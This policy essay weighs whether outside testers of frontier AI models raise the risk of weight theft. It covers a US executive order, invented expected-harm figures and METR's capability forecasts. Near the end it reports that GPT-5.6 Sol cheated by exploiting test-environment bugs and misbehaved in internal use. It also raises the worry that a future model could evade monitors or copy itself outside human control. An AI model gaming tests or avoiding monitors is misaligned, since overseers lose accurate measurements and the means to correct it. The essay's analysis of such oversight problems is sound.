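The order also involves more agencies. Several developers already had voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about a week with each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, according to miclchen. The new framework adds classified tests led by national security agencies. The order separately directs the government to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These users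 want to defend their systems, not evaluate the model, and many have small security teams. If they get logins before general release, they could easily outnumber the testers.

Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Senator Warner and his colleagues have since criticised the administration's oversight of frontier models as chaotic and opaque. Developers and agencies could help outsiders judge the risk by disclosing whether any agency holds a copy of the weights, while still keeping most technical details secret.

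### How much risk a tester adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.5% chance each month that someone steals the weights from the developer, and that a theft would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from theft at the developer is then 0.5 units a month. Suppose also that an outside tester has worse security, with a 2% chance of a break-in each month.

If the tester has only a login, an intruder who breaks into the tester's systems gets some answers from the model before the developer closes the account. If this does 1 unit of harm, the tester adds 0.02 units of expected harm a month, or 4% of the developer's own exposure of 0.5 units. If the tester holds a copy of the weights, it adds 2 units a month, which makes the total five times the developer's own exposure. Holding a copy would double the exposure even if the tester's security were as good as the developer's.

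The difference grows if the tester keeps the copy after finishing the test. If the harm from a theft stays the same, a copy left on a forgotten server for six months adds 12 units, even if the test took only a week. A login that the developer cancels after a week adds almost nothing.

The harm from a stolen login could be far more than 1 unit if the model is very good at hacking or has no safeguards. If it were 20 units, each tester would add 0.4 units a month, nearly as much as the developer's own exposure. This is a good reason to limit how long testers can use helpful-only versions and to watch those accounts closely. But the added harm would come from misuse of the model, and testers' access wouldn't make theft of the weights more likely.

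The added risk also depends on the number of testers. In the example, ten testers with ordinary logins would add 0.2 units a month, or 40% of the developer's exposure. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team (staff who attack a system to find its faults) tested GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen, who notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester.

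But outsiders other than safety testers often get early access too. Anthropic let some outside users try Claude Opus 4.6 in a pilot before launch, and OpenAI did something similar with Nvidia employees and GPT-5.5. If a developer shut out evaluators to prevent theft but kept its customer previews, it would remove only some of the early accounts, and possibly the most useful ones.

The argument that outside testing makes theft more likely is weak for testers who only send queries, the arrangement the published accounts mostly describe. It would be strong for any tester or agency that received a copy of the weights.

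### Whether testers can make the weights safer

Supporters of outside testing can reply that testers may find security faults the developer missed. In the invented example, a tester with an ordinary login adds 0.02 units of risk in a month. Reducing the chance of theft from the developer by only 4% for that month would offset this. Finding one serious weakness could easily lower the risk by more than that.

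But tests of a model's abilities don't measure how well the developer protects it. SecureBio measured GPT-5's knowledge of biology, and METR measured how well the model worked on its own. Neither test would normally reveal that too many employees could read the weights, or that an old checkpoint was on a research cluster. A security firm hired to attack the developer's systems would be more likely to find such faults, and it wouldn't need the real model, because the developer could set up a decoy file of the same size for it to steal.

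Model evaluators can still ask useful questions about security. Before assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a checklist. OpenAI replied that it didn't let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight and didn't rely on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Answering such questions may help a developer notice a problem, but its answers can also be wrong.

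Outside testers also tend to start late. According to OpenAI, METR objected to this again after testing GPT-5, saying that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed.

METR responded by using its evaluation of each model to anticipate the capabilities of the next. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated the length of tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It then extended the past trend six months ahead. Because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in-house before the launch, METR moved its starting point back by 60 days. It chose that figure before OpenAI told it anything about the subject, so the 60 days allow for an unknown pre-release window but don't show that there was one.

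The forecast's pessimistic limit was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR's main concerns were that a model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or copy itself and survive outside human control. It judged that even models with a limit of 20 hours probably could not do either. A warning of this kind can come early enough for the developer to improve its security before training the more capable model.

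The method works only if testers can still measure what models can do. In June 2026 METR estimated a length of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, within the earlier limit. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and when METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considers neither number a robust measurement.

METR also thinks outsiders will eventually need deeper access. It was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving during internal use. But if monitoring caught a future model misbehaving less often, the model might be behaving better, or it might only have learned to avoid the monitors. METR says a traditional test before launch can't show which, because the tester would need "deep access to internal systems". An evaluator with that access could also see more of how the developer protects its weights,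 and so might find more of the weaknesses a thief could exploit. The developer would have another insider to vet and supervise, but it wouldn't have to move the weights.
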